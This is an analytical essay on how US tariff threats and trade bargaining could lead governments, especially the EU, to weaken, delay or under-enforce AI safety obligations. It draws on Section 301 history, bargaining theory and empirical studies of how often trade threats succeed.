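# How trade disputes and tariff bargaining could trade away AI safety rules

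## What trade linkage is and which AI safety rules it could reach

In October 2026 the United States again warned that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest digital platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, relayed the message to member governments, according to a POLITICO report that Penfrat (2026) quoted on Mastodon.

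Trade linkage means making a tariff, market access or another trade benefit depend on a change in a rule that is not about trade. For example, steel has no connection with how Google presents search results, which the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) governs, until a negotiator puts both into one bargain. In November 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington would come up with "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if the EU rolled back its technology rules (Bloomberg, *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). Negotiators could use the same method on AI safety obligations, which are legal duties on AI developers or deployers that aim to prevent serious harm. Those duties fall mostly on American companies, and the United States now uses tariffs as a bargaining tool more than any other country.

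A trading partner rarely needs a country to drop a rule entirely. It can benefit from dilution, which means any weakening of the rule and takes five forms. Suppose a country has, or is planning, a law that requires developers to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before release.

- Repeal: parliament strikes the testing duty out of the law.
- Delay: the duty's start date moves from 2027 to 2029.
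- Narrower scope: the size threshold rises until the duty covers two models instead of twenty.
- Softer enforcement: the duty stays in force and the regulator stops opening cases.
- A bill that never appears: the ministry drafts the law and does not send it to parliament.

Repealing, delaying or narrowing a law changes the public statute book, but softer enforcement or a bill that is never introduced is much harder to see. A government can therefore refuse one kind of concession in public while making another in private. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said in April 2026 that "we cannot give anything that concerns our legislation" but that the EU was ready to talk, as Euronews (2026) reported. On a narrow reading, his statement protects the text of the law but leaves open how strictly the Commission enforces it, which was the subject of the October message. Governments can also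 face pressure before they pass a law. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that were only planning new digital services taxes (taxes on the revenue that large digital companies earn in a country), according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. When a government fails to adopt or enforce a rule because it fears such a dispute, trade lawyers call this regulatory chill.

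### The American tools

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is the tool that bears most directly on foreign regulation. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) respond to a foreign government's acts, policies or practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden or restrict US commerce. Both conditions are broad. The statute treats a practice as unreasonable if it is unfair and inequitable, even if it breaks no trade agreement. Feng (2026) pointed out in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* that "commerce" includes services and investment as well as goods. It therefore covers selling access to an AI model, which is a service.

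A case runs from investigation to finding to remedy. The largest recent one, on forced labour, took nineteen weeks. USTR opened investigations of 60 economies on 12 March 2026 to determine whether each had failed to ban imports of goods made with forced labour. It held hearings in late April and consulted more than 45 of the governments. On 2 June it found the failure unreasonable and proposed tariffs, then took over 1,600 written comments and heard more than 100 witnesses in July. It imposed the tariffs on 23 July. According to USTR (2026), the president directed the agency both to open the investigations and to take the final action. The procedure therefore slows a president down and produces a public record, but it probably does little to stop one who has already decided to act.

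Retaliation need not target the sector where the dispute began. Yan Guangpu, a trade-remedy specialist whom Feng interviewed, observed that when the EU regulates an American platform, Section 301 typically shifts the cost to European exporters with no link to technology. Those exporters then have a reason to lobby against a rule they had never thought about. USTR can also target services directly. Fortune (2025) described how, in December 2025, the agency threatened the EU with retaliation over the DMA and the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content and systemic risks. USTR wrote that US law "permits the assessment of fees or restrictions on foreign services". Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the European firms USTR named as enjoying free access to the American market included Mistral AI, the French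 developer of language models. An AI company could therefore be a target of retaliation as well as a beneficiary.

A Section 301 case can end in a settlement too, since the statute allows USTR to sign an agreement in which the other government commits to remove or phase out the practice. Recent tariff schedules offer lower rates to governments that make a deal. In the forced-labour case, economies that already had an import ban, or had promised one in a trade agreement with Washington, generally got a rate of 10%, while most others got 12.5%. This is not strictly linkage, because an import ban is itself a trade rule, and Washington was asking for a tougher law. But the same kind of schedule would work just as well for a demand to loosen one. In November 2026 USTR proposed further tariffs on 14 economies over industrial overcapacity, and for two of them it published separate rates with and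 without a deal. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) gives these as 17% with a deal and as much as 25% without one for India, and 20% and as much as 35% for Vietnam.

Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the Commerce Department investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security, and if it finds that they do, the president may restrict them. Foreign regulation is not part of the legal test. Digital rules can come up later, in negotiation, because a president who has set a high tariff can offer to lower it in return for something else. The US tariff on European steel, for example, stood at 50% when Lutnick offered to lower it if the EU eased its tech rules, according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Goods under Section 232 tariffs are exempt from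 the forced-labour tariffs, as EY's *USTR finalizes Section 301 forced labor tariffs on 60 economies* (2026) explains, so relief for steelmakers has to come through a separate bargain.

Until February 2026 the administration had a faster tool than either. In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The act lets a president "regulate" imports, but the power to tax belongs to Congress, and a power to regulate does not necessarily include it. The decision removed the legal basis of the "reciprocal" tariffs that had covered almost every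 trading partner since April 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

The administration first filled the gap with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows temporary import surcharges for up to 150 days. The forced-labour tariffs took effect on 24 July, the day the Section 122 tariff expired. The administration said they covered 99.4% of US imports, although Steptoe's *From IEEPA to Section 301* (2026) lists wide exemptions. According to Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026), the Commission called the new duties unjustified and concentrated on keeping the total for EU goods under 15%, the ceiling in the July 2025 EU–US tariff arrangement known as the Turnberry deal.

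This matters for regulation because Section 301 requires a president to object to a foreign act, policy or practice, whereas the emergency powers allowed Trump to tax imports from a country without criticising any of its laws. An administration that wants to rebuild its tariffs under Section 301 therefore has a reason to keep looking for foreign rules it can call unreasonable, and digital rules are already high on its list. The Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA on 23 July, and Trump said the next day that a Section 301 investigation would follow (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). Two days before the fine, 25 members of Congress had written to the president suggesting trade investigations of EU technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*).

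Whether Section 301 authorises the July tariffs is still unsettled. Steptoe expected them to be harder to overturn than the earlier ones, because Section 301 mentions tariffs explicitly and USTR had followed the required steps. Federal courts had already ruled against the tariff programme twice in 2026, according to *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026). Importers sued on the day the July tariffs began. One complaint, according to Akerman (2026), is that USTR never adequately linked each country's forced-labour policy to a burden on US commerce. But a win for the importers on this point would probably not help a government defending a digital rule, because a fine on a named American company, or a delay to its product, is a far easier burden to document than the effect of a missing import ban.

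### The duties and who carries them

AI safety obligations come in a few main kinds. Risk assessment duties require a developer to identify and record how its system could cause serious harm. Testing duties require evidence, for instance from attempts to get a model to help with a cyberattack. Incident reporting duties require telling a regulator when something has gone wrong, usually within a deadline. Inspection duties give officials or outside evaluators access to the model, the company's records or its staff. Deployment limits ban a use or release, or set conditions on it. The EU AI Act sets duties by level of risk and combines several of these kinds for the most powerful general-purpose models (models usable for many tasks).

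AI safety rules are unlikely to be equally exposed to trade bargaining. Trade officials use the term non-tariff barrier for a regulation, tax or practice, other than a tariff, that they say impedes exports. A limit on deployment fits this definition most easily, since it can keep a product off the market altogether. Mandatory testing fits almost as easily if each country requires its own tests, because that delays a launch and multiplies the cost. Giving inspectors access invites a complaint about trade secrets. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, has already made that complaint about competition rules. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he called two European Commission actions on Google's Android and search services "a de facto forced technology transfer". A regulator that asks to examine a model's weights (the numbers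 that training produces and that make up the model) should expect the same complaint. Risk assessments and incident reports cost a large developer little, so it is harder to see a government offering a tariff concession to get rid of them.

Most of the companies that train the most capable models are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A safety law that applies only above some level of computing power or capability will therefore mainly affect American firms, even if its drafters never considered nationality. US officials already object to this pattern in the DMA. Eunews (2025) quoted their complaint, made in Brussels in November 2025, that the DMA's thresholds affect "almost exclusively US companies". Defenders of an AI safety law can reply that its threshold is based on danger, and that a Chinese or French developer who crosses it has the same duties. That is a good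 answer to a charge of discrimination, but a weaker defence under Section 301, because USTR can call the rule unreasonable without alleging discrimination.

AI safety duties may provoke less American hostility than platform laws do. Much of the American anger is about money. Greer, for example, complained that the EU's fines on Google alone totalled more than 2% of the EU budget. A duty to test a model takes no revenue from a company that complies, and it does not shift business to a European rival. None of the Section 301 actions of July and November 2026 concerned an AI safety duty.

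### Four questions for each case

A country may weaken a rule during a tariff dispute because of the dispute, or for domestic reasons that would have been enough on their own. Four questions help distinguish the two cases.

1. Did a trading partner demand the change?
2. Did the change follow the demand in time?
3. Is there a sufficient domestic cause?
4. Is there a written concession, or testimony from someone in a position to know?

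A documented demand shows which rule was under pressure, but not whether anyone gave way. Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, answered Lutnick's steel offer within hours by saying that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation". The lack of a public demand is weak evidence that trade pressure played no part. The October 2026 message became known only because two people talked to a reporter, and regulatory chill can happen without any demand.

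Timing is useful mainly for ruling out explanations, since a change that came before a demand cannot be a response to it. But Washington makes demands so often that nearly every change comes after one of them. The Commission presented a package to simplify the AI Act in November 2025, the week before Lutnick and Greer came to Brussels with their conditions for lowering steel tariffs. The package came too early to be a concession to that visit, but it came four months after the Turnberry deal in July. The order of events alone cannot settle which starting point is right.

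The question about domestic causes matters most and is the hardest to answer. A new government, lobbying by local industry or a regulator without staff may each be enough to explain a delay, in which case trade pressure was not necessary. Trade pressure may still have made the delay longer, or given a minister an excuse to do something they already wanted to do. Domestic causes and trade pressure also overlap, because a large American company can lobby in Brussels against a rule and in Washington for a tariff threat against the same rule.

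Written concessions and testimony are the best positive evidence of trade linkage, but the people who supply them have interests. American officials gain by announcing that a partner gave in, and European officials gain by denying it. A government may also formally concede something it had already decided to drop. When the concession is softer enforcement, there is often no written record.

An episode from September 2025 shows how the questions combine. The Hill reported that the Commission held off fining Google while the EU waited for the United States to announce a cut in car tariffs. Trump had threatened new tariffs against countries with "discriminatory" digital rules days earlier, so there was a general demand and the timing fits. No domestic reason for the pause stands out, and Reuters traced it to Šefčovič, the official in charge of the tariff talks, who had raised questions about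 the decision. Trade pressure very probably caused the delay, but it lasted only a few days. The Commission fined Google before the week was over, and Trump responded by threatening a Section 301 case.

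## What bargaining theory says about trading a regulation for a tariff cut

The pause in the Google case looks like a small trade, with a fine delayed by a few days in return for easier progress toward lower car tariffs. Both sides can gain from such a trade if they value the two concessions differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cut in the US steel tariff is worth €2 billion to the EU and costs the United States €1 billion, while a delay to a European digital rule costs the EU €0.5 billion and is worth €1.5 billion to the United States. Neither side would make its concession without getting something in return. If they swap, the EU gains €1.5 billion and the United States gains €0.5 billion.

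Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, drew this argument from the economics of exchange. They thought that in most of the well-publicised linkages of their day, a country with more power in one area was trying to use it in others. They saw mutual gain as an additional reason to link issues.

Whether a swap is exchange or coercion depends partly on the starting point. If Washington raised the steel tariff to have something to trade away, the swap leaves the EU better off than under the tariff but worse off than before the dispute. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across unrelated economic relationships, which it uses to demand costly actions. A swap can also be both exchange and coercion. *Comment on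 Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's point that a dominant state can make both sides better off while steering the outcome as close as possible to its own ideal.

Adding an issue can also prevent a deal. Sebenius (1983) showed in *Negotiation arithmetic* that an added issue can create room for an agreement, give the stronger party a one-sided gain, or shrink the existing room for agreement. A steel deal that both sides wanted could fail because the United States attached a demand on digital rules that the EU could not meet. Linkage can also raise a standard. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, studied proposals to link a public good, such as environmental protection, to a separate economic issue. Linking the two can bring more countries into the environmental agreement,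 but it may leave fewer cooperating on the economic issue.

### Ratification at home

These arguments treat each government as one person with one set of preferences. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, dropped that assumption. He described negotiation as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains both with foreigners and with parliament, ministries and interest groups at home. Putnam defines a country's win-set as all the international agreements that would get the necessary domestic support. That support can take forms other than a vote, since a union can also block a deal by refusing to cooperate. An agreement is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

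A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but it also makes the negotiator easier to press for concessions. A negotiator who can truthfully say "my parliament would never accept this" has more bargaining power, a point Putnam takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. But both sides may narrow their win-sets until no deal is possible.

The EU has a small win-set (the range of deals that could win approval at home) on the text of its laws, because the Parliament and the member governments must agree to any change. This made Šefčovič's refusal to trade away legislation believable. The win-set on enforcement is much larger, because the Commission can act mostly on its own. Putnam's argument implies that officials are in a weaker position in international bargaining when they face fewer constraints at home, so a regulator with wide discretion may be less able to protect a rule that foreigners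 dislike.

Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1% of its national product, the United States agreed to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980, and Japan agreed to pursue 7% growth. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy but was too weak to get it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant but privately favoured the stimulus. Putnam argues that foreign pressure was necessary but would have failed without those domestic allies.

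Putnam calls part of this synergistic linkage. Some voters who oppose freeing oil prices would accept it in exchange for export jobs, but no domestic politician can offer them jobs that depend on growth abroad. An international deal can give them that option without changing their preferences.

The Bonn story makes it harder to say whether domestic causes were enough to change a rule. A ministry that wants a lighter AI law but cannot get it past its colleagues may welcome an American threat. In that case, the domestic cause and the threat both contribute, but neither is enough alone. Even insiders may disagree about how much each mattered. One finance ministry official attributed 70% of Japan's 1978 concession to foreign pressure, while a trade ministry official guessed half.

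### Exporters join the argument

Agriculture was a hard test for linkage because farmers in Japan and Europe were organised, angry and good at stopping imports. In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, Davis (2001) examined 267 cases from 1970 to 1999 in which the United States asked Japan or the EU to open a farm market. She graded each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation. She also scored how firmly the negotiation tied farm products to industrial goods or services, from zero for talks about agriculture alone to three for a package that countries had to accept or reject as a whole.

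Other things being equal, moving from no link to the strongest link raised the predicted chance of major liberalisation by about 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in the EU. Davis argues this is because a package gives manufacturers a reason to lobby against farmers. In December 1991 the head of the GATT, then the world trade body, combined every part of a large negotiating round into a single draft. Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on farming, and Japan later opened its rice market slightly. In Asia-Pacific talks in 1998, where countries could pick what to accept, Japanese business stayed mostly silent and the government refused to make concessions on fish. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) followed several negotiations in more detail and again found that linkage changed which groups mobilised.

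It is hard to say how far this applies to AI rules. Davis found a strong effect for formal packages in which exporters could win new markets. Lutnick's steel offer was a much looser bilateral bargain, the kind that scores one on Davis's scale. American threats, as distinct from offers, had no significant effect in her European cases. But no group defends AI safety obligations nearly as forcefully as French or Japanese farmers defend farm protection, so carmakers lobbying for a softer AI law would face weaker opposition.

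### Why a trade deal need not touch the rule

In *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions* (2001), Bagwell and Staiger reach nearly the opposite conclusion about what governments should bargain over. They ask whether the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT, should negotiate labour and environmental standards. In their model, two countries trade two goods, and each government sets a tariff and a domestic standard. A government's welfare depends on its own standard, domestic prices and the world price. The other country's standard affects that welfare only through the world price.

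If a country tightens a standard in a way that reduces imports, and cuts a tariff by enough to restore them, its trading partner is no worse off. Bagwell and Staiger therefore separate market access, meaning how much a country will import at a given world price, from the mix of policies that produces it. They prove that governments acting on their own allow too little market access, because each tries to shift costs onto foreigners by moving world prices. Given that level of access, though, each government chooses its standards efficiently, judged by its own goals.

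Under an agreement on tariffs alone, a government may be tempted to use a standard to take back some of the market access it gave by promising a low tariff. Trade law addresses this with the non-violation complaint, which a country can bring when a partner's new policy breaks no rule but unexpectedly takes away promised access. If an AI testing law cost foreign sellers €100 million a year in lost access, their government could claim equivalent access elsewhere or withdraw some of its own, but the testing law would stay. By the same logic, a country that loosens a standard gives foreign sellers more access, and Bagwell and Staiger would let it raise a tariff in return, which WTO rules do not allow. In a later paper, Bagwell and Staiger (2019) argue more generally that careful design can reduce, and sometimes remove, the tension between national sovereignty and international aims.

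This is a good reply to the claim that trade bargaining has to include domestic regulation, but it has some gaps when applied to AI safety. Governments rarely use the complaint, perhaps because a domestic policy's effect on trade is so hard to measure. It accounted for 14 of more than 250 proceedings between 1947 and 1995. Bagwell and Staiger also assume that harm crosses borders only through prices. An AI model released in one country can help an attacker in another, so other governments have a direct interest in how well its developer tested it. That interest is a reason to negotiate stricter safety rules, and it doesn't support a government that wants weaker ones.

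A more practical problem is that Washington may want something other than market access. If it objects to fines on specific companies, or fears that other countries will copy a law, a lower tariff on American beef will not resolve its objection.

### When a government gives in

A simple inequality brings most of these considerations together. It is illustrative only. A government concedes when

p(1 − s)T > V + R

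T is the loss the tariff would cause, and p is the chance that the other side carries out its threat. V is what the rule is worth to the government, R is the loss from inviting further demands, and s is the chance that the tariff comes back even after a concession.

If a government resists, it keeps its rule but expects to lose pT. If it concedes, it loses V and R for certain and still expects to lose spT, because the tariff comes anyway in a share s of the cases where resisting would have brought it. Conceding has the smaller expected loss if V + R + spT is less than pT, which rearranges into the inequality.

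In this example, a tariff would cost €2 billion and has a 40% chance of being imposed, V is €0.5 billion, and R is €0.2 billion. If a concession settles the matter, s is zero. The left side is then 0.4 × 2, or €0.8 billion, and the right side is €0.7 billion, so the government concedes. If s rises to 0.25, the left side falls to 0.4 × 0.75 × 2, or €0.6 billion, and the government resists. It also resists if s is zero and p falls to 0.3, because the left side is again €0.6 billion.

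The decision in this example flips once s passes 0.125 or p drops below 0.35. No government knows s or p that precisely, so two sensible ministers could disagree about the same threat.

Writers on coercion have paid less attention to s than to p. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that a threat works only if the target believes the coercer will hold back once it complies, and that this belief depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. Pauly (2025) adds in *The Art of Coercion* that whatever makes a threat more believable tends to make the promise of restraint less so. If a president's bluster raises p from 0.4 to 0.5 but also raises s from zero to 0.4, the left side of the example falls from €0.8 billion to €0.6 billion. Pauly's cases concern nuclear weapons programmes, where the stakes are far higher, but the logic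 should hold for tariffs.

The model in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) bears on R. In it, a rival starts coercive bargaining only if it expects to extract something, and the defender does better where an informal norm of resisting coercion is strong. A concession that weakens the norm therefore makes another demand more likely. Lutnick made his steel offer only four months after the Turnberry deal, and a European official who remembers that would not set R at zero.

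T and V are political as well as economic quantities. Putnam argues that negotiators should value a concession from abroad by how much it helps them win ratification at home, which may have little to do with its value to the nation. A tariff on a swing region's factories can therefore matter more to them than a larger one spread across the country. V is the rule's value to the government of the day, which can be well below its value to the public.

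The inequality also helps explain why dilution is more likely than repeal. Suppose the regulator could quietly open fewer cases, at a cost in V of only €0.1 billion. With R unchanged, the right side drops to €0.3 billion, and the government would concede in all three versions of the example. This assumes that Washington would offer the same tariff cut for softer enforcement as for repeal, which it may not.

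### What makes a rule easy to trade

A rule is easier to trade away when no particular group would lose much without it. Putnam expects the groups with the most concentrated stakes to have special influence over whether a deal passes, and AI safety obligations create few groups with a concentrated stake in keeping them. These obligations lower the chance of an accident that may never happen, and the benefit is spread over the whole population and partly over people abroad. The benefit is also hard to demonstrate, because a minister cannot point to a disaster that a testing duty prevented.

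V may be low before any trading partner asks for anything. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments that see AI as an arms race say they support responsible AI but put off real constraints. It cites the G7's Hiroshima Process, under which risk reports are voluntary, as an example.

Davis recounts how the EU kept its ban on American hormone-treated beef despite two adverse trade rulings and retaliatory sanctions. The ban had two advantages that a duty to test AI models lacks. Shoppers can picture the beef on their plates, and the ban probably suited European cattle farmers too.

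When the executive has discretion over enforcement, it can easily deliver a concession because nobody has to vote for it. AI safety obligations are also vulnerable to this kind of concession. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission itself supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and it can choose how many cases to open and how hard to press them. It has more discretion over a requirement like an "adequate" risk assessment than over a fixed deadline for reporting an incident.

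A foreign government has a reason to complain about a regulation when its companies bear the cost, as they do with most requirements on the largest AI developers. Some European companies gain from the DMA and will defend it, but a testing requirement doesn't obviously help any European competitor. Some European firms would welcome its removal, because they develop models themselves or want the newest American ones without delay. These firms are the kind of domestic allies that mattered so much at Bonn. Still, the EU passed the AI Act despite US opposition. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, attributes this to the EU's market size and regulatory capacity. A smaller country with the same law would be less protected from foreign pressure.

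Courts can undo a bargain after both sides have signed it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, meaning that the negotiator intended to keep the promise but could not. A trading partner that expects this will offer less in return. People can go to court over how a foreign state treats their personal data once it crosses the Atlantic, but they usually have no claim yet over an AI accident that might one day harm them. A court could review the formal repeal of a safety duty, but it is much harder to see who would sue over an investigation that a regulator never opened.

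On all four counts, AI safety obligations look easier to trade than most regulation. But the gains that Tollison and Willett describe exist only if the US government values changing a rule more than the other government values keeping it, and American anger so far has been mostly about money. Each demand uses up some bargaining power, so an administration will probably start with the rules that cost its companies most.

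A visible accident could reverse much of this. If an AI system caused deaths or shut down a hospital network, voters would have a concrete harm in mind, and the victims would become the concentrated group that the rule had lacked. Suppose V rose from €0.5 billion to €2 billion. The right side of the inequality would then be €2.2 billion, so the government would not concede even if a tariff costing €2 billion were certain. Quiet concessions would also be harder because journalists and opposition parties would be watching the regulator. Putnam describes a similar effect in the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, where public controversy drew in people who cared less about what would happen without a deal, leaving negotiators on both sides less room to compromise. The accident might also lower p, since an American president would find it awkward to threaten tariffs over a testing duty that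 American voters had begun to support. How long these effects would last is uncertain. If attention faded before parliament wrote a stricter duty into law, V could fall again while the regulator kept all of its discretion.

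## How often trade threats and trade law have changed other countries' rules

The fullest record of how often governments give in to trade threats concerns Section 301. Elliott and Bayard (1994), in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, examined 72 cases and judged about half of them at least partly successful for the United States. They counted a case as a success only if the other government had carried out at least part of what Washington asked for, not just signed a promise.

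*Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions* (Elliott and Richardson, 1997) extended the sample to 87 cases and graded the outcomes using official records, press reports and interviews. Twelve cases ended with no agreement. In 30, the other government signed an agreement but failed to implement it or later reversed it. In 34 it settled some of the issues, and in 11 it settled substantially all of them. Counting these last two groups as successes, the success rate was 45 out of 87, or 52%, but Washington got nearly everything it wanted in only 13% of cases. The 52% figure is probably the better guide to how often a threat weakens a foreign rule, and the 13% figure to how often it removes one.

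In many of the 30 broken agreements, negotiators promised laws that their legislatures did not pass as promised. Brazil, for example, settled a dispute over intellectual property in 1994 by promising new patent and copyright laws, but its congress missed both deadlines.

Washington succeeded in 20 of 27 cases about tariffs and quotas, but in only 25 of 60 (42%) about everything else, including subsidies, services, intellectual property and domestic regulation. An AI safety obligation belongs in the second group. Elliott and Richardson found that countries more dependent on the American market were also more likely to concede. If a country's exports to the United States, as a share of its national product, were 6.9 percentage points above the average, its likelihood of conceding was about 13.5 points higher.

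The value of the trade at stake made no detectable difference. Neither did explicit public threats, even when USTR published a list of the goods it would target. Elliott and Richardson suggest that such threats may have made other countries more resistant. With only 87 cases, though, their analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

*Constraining and supporting effects of the multilateral trading system on U.S. unilateralism* (Benavente, 2010) extended the record to 2009. Of its 117 cases, 59% were at least partly successful, as were 59% of the 73 cases in which the United States never threatened retaliation. Excluding cases where an international panel had already ruled for the United States, 10 of the 14 cases in which it only threatened retaliation were at least partly successful, compared with 6 of the 18 in which it imposed sanctions. The higher rate for threats alone could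 be chance because the group is so small. The low rate for imposed sanctions is harder to attribute to chance, but it does not mean that sanctions made governments more stubborn.

### Counting the threats that worked

A government that would rather change a rule than face a tariff has reason to do so before the tariff is imposed. Those that hold out are mostly governments that can bear the cost or care a great deal about the rule. A list of imposed sanctions therefore overrepresents failed threats, because many successful threats never led to sanctions.

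For years, the standard data on sanctions gave a success rate of 34%, but only 5 of the 116 cases had ended at the threat stage. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested how much this mattered with 195 American cases about trade, labour standards and the environment. US law sets out a formal procedure for making threats in these areas, which makes them easier to find.

| American demand | Success when the US only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
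|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Better labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Stronger environmental protection | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |

Across all three groups, threats alone succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 42% for imposed sanctions. The trade row reuses the Section 301 cases described above, so it is not independent evidence. The difference in that row is also just short of statistical significance at the 10% level.

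The environmental row is the most interesting for AI because it concerns domestic regulation and the success rates are high. But the United States was asking for stricter rules, which environmental groups in the target country can support. Support for weakening a safety rule would have to come from industry. The row shows that trade threats can change regulation, but it provides little evidence about how often they would weaken it.

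A larger data set shows a smaller gap between the success rates of threats and sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) records 1,412 cases worldwide, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. If negotiated settlements count as successes, threats succeeded in 262 of those 567 cases (46%) and sanctions succeeded in 314 of the other 845 (37%).

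The definition of success matters more than that gap. Morgan and colleagues found an overall success rate for economic pressure of 27% when they required the target to give in at least partly and treated unknown outcomes as failures. The rate was 56% when they also counted negotiated settlements as successes and excluded unknown outcomes.

Threats can also look more effective than they are because governments choose whom to threaten and can leave alone the countries that would resist. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) estimates what each of 80 economies would lose if it stopped trading with each of the others. In the median pair, one side would lose more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy, so a powerful country has plenty of weaker partners to choose from. The paper ranks the United States above each of its 79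 partners individually, but EU countries negotiate as a bloc.

Elliott and Richardson raise a further problem from the economics of lawsuits. Complainants tend not to bring cases they expect to lose, and defendants who expect to lose tend to settle before the case begins. The remaining cases are the uncertain ones, and each side wins about half of them. A 52% success rate could therefore appear whether American leverage was strong or weak, which is a serious objection to using it as a measure of power. The figure is less misleading as a measure of what happens once Washington has opened a formal case.

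### Complaints under trade law

The United States has often pursued complaints through the GATT or the WTO, where a panel judges whether the other country has broken an agreement. Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist writing in Good Authority, compared this approach with unilateral pressure in 189 American trade actions from 1975 to 2000. The United States was 34% less likely to win concessions when it acted unilaterally, although it could then threaten heavier retaliation. Pelc attributes this to the resistance that unilateral pressure provokes in the targeted country.

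Benavente's counts show that the legal system affected US success even without threats. When Washington never threatened retaliation, it was at least partly successful in 10 of 25 GATT disputes and 15 of 18 WTO disputes. A losing country could block a ruling under GATT, but the WTO ended that veto. Benavente also found that disputes settled more often in their early stages than after a panel had ruled.

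WTO disputes and unilateral threats probably differ in success rate partly because they involve different kinds of cases. Governments have a reason to take strong legal arguments to a WTO panel, and may prefer to use threats when their arguments are weak. The United States has recently pressed its demands on digital rules mostly through unilateral threats, so the WTO success rate is a poor guide to how often those demands will succeed.

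### Rules that governments delay or never write

None of these counts includes a government that drops a plan because it expects trouble. Elliott and Richardson acknowledge that they could not see when a country privately changed course to avoid a petition, but they did find traces of this. Companies filed 28 petitions between 1980 and 1990 that USTR never formally accepted, and six of these had enough evidence to conclude that USTR had used the possibility of an investigation as leverage. In 1989 South Korea and Taiwan negotiated agreements because they feared that Washington would name them as priority targets, though Elliott and Richardson coded Taiwan's agreement as a failure.

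A WTO panel considered the same problem when other countries challenged Section 301 itself. As Benavente recounts, the panel said that a law reserving the right to act unilaterally could have a "chilling effect" on governments and markets, even if nobody used it. The panel still found the disputed sections consistent with WTO rules.

Tobacco packaging provides both an example of regulatory chill and a counterexample. Australia passed a law in 2011 that removed branding from cigarette packs. Philip Morris challenged the law through an investment claim, and several countries complained to the WTO. New Zealand's government announced in 2013 that it would introduce a similar law but might wait for the outcome of the Australian cases. It passed the law in September 2016, nine months after a tribunal dismissed the Philip Morris claim. Ireland and the United Kingdom legislated in March 2015, while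 the investment claim and the WTO complaints were still pending. The threat of litigation probably contributed to New Zealand's delay, but it did not stop Ireland or the United Kingdom, which faced much the same legal uncertainty.

Such examples are difficult to turn into a rate. Countries that regulate heavily are likely to attract more investment claims, so a simple comparison could show environmental rules growing fastest in the countries that investors sue most, even if every claim slowed a rule down. A better test would compare similar countries before and after a claim, or follow one policy across many countries while a claim against it is pending. Both methods need a list of laws that governments were considering, which would leave out ideas that officials abandoned before publishing a draft.

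### The tariff deals of 2025 and 2026

No recent study has yet coded the outcome of each demand, as Elliott and Bayard's did. The closest is Bloomberg's *Trump Carries Out One in Four Tariff Threats* (2026), which counts threats. It found that Trump had made 49 tariff threats by January 2026 and carried out about a quarter of them.

In the earlier inequality, p is the chance of a tariff if the target refuses, and it could be well above 0.25. Trump may have dropped some of his threats because the target conceded, and those cases don't show what would have followed a refusal. The government in the example would resist if p were 0.25, but it might not if p were much higher.

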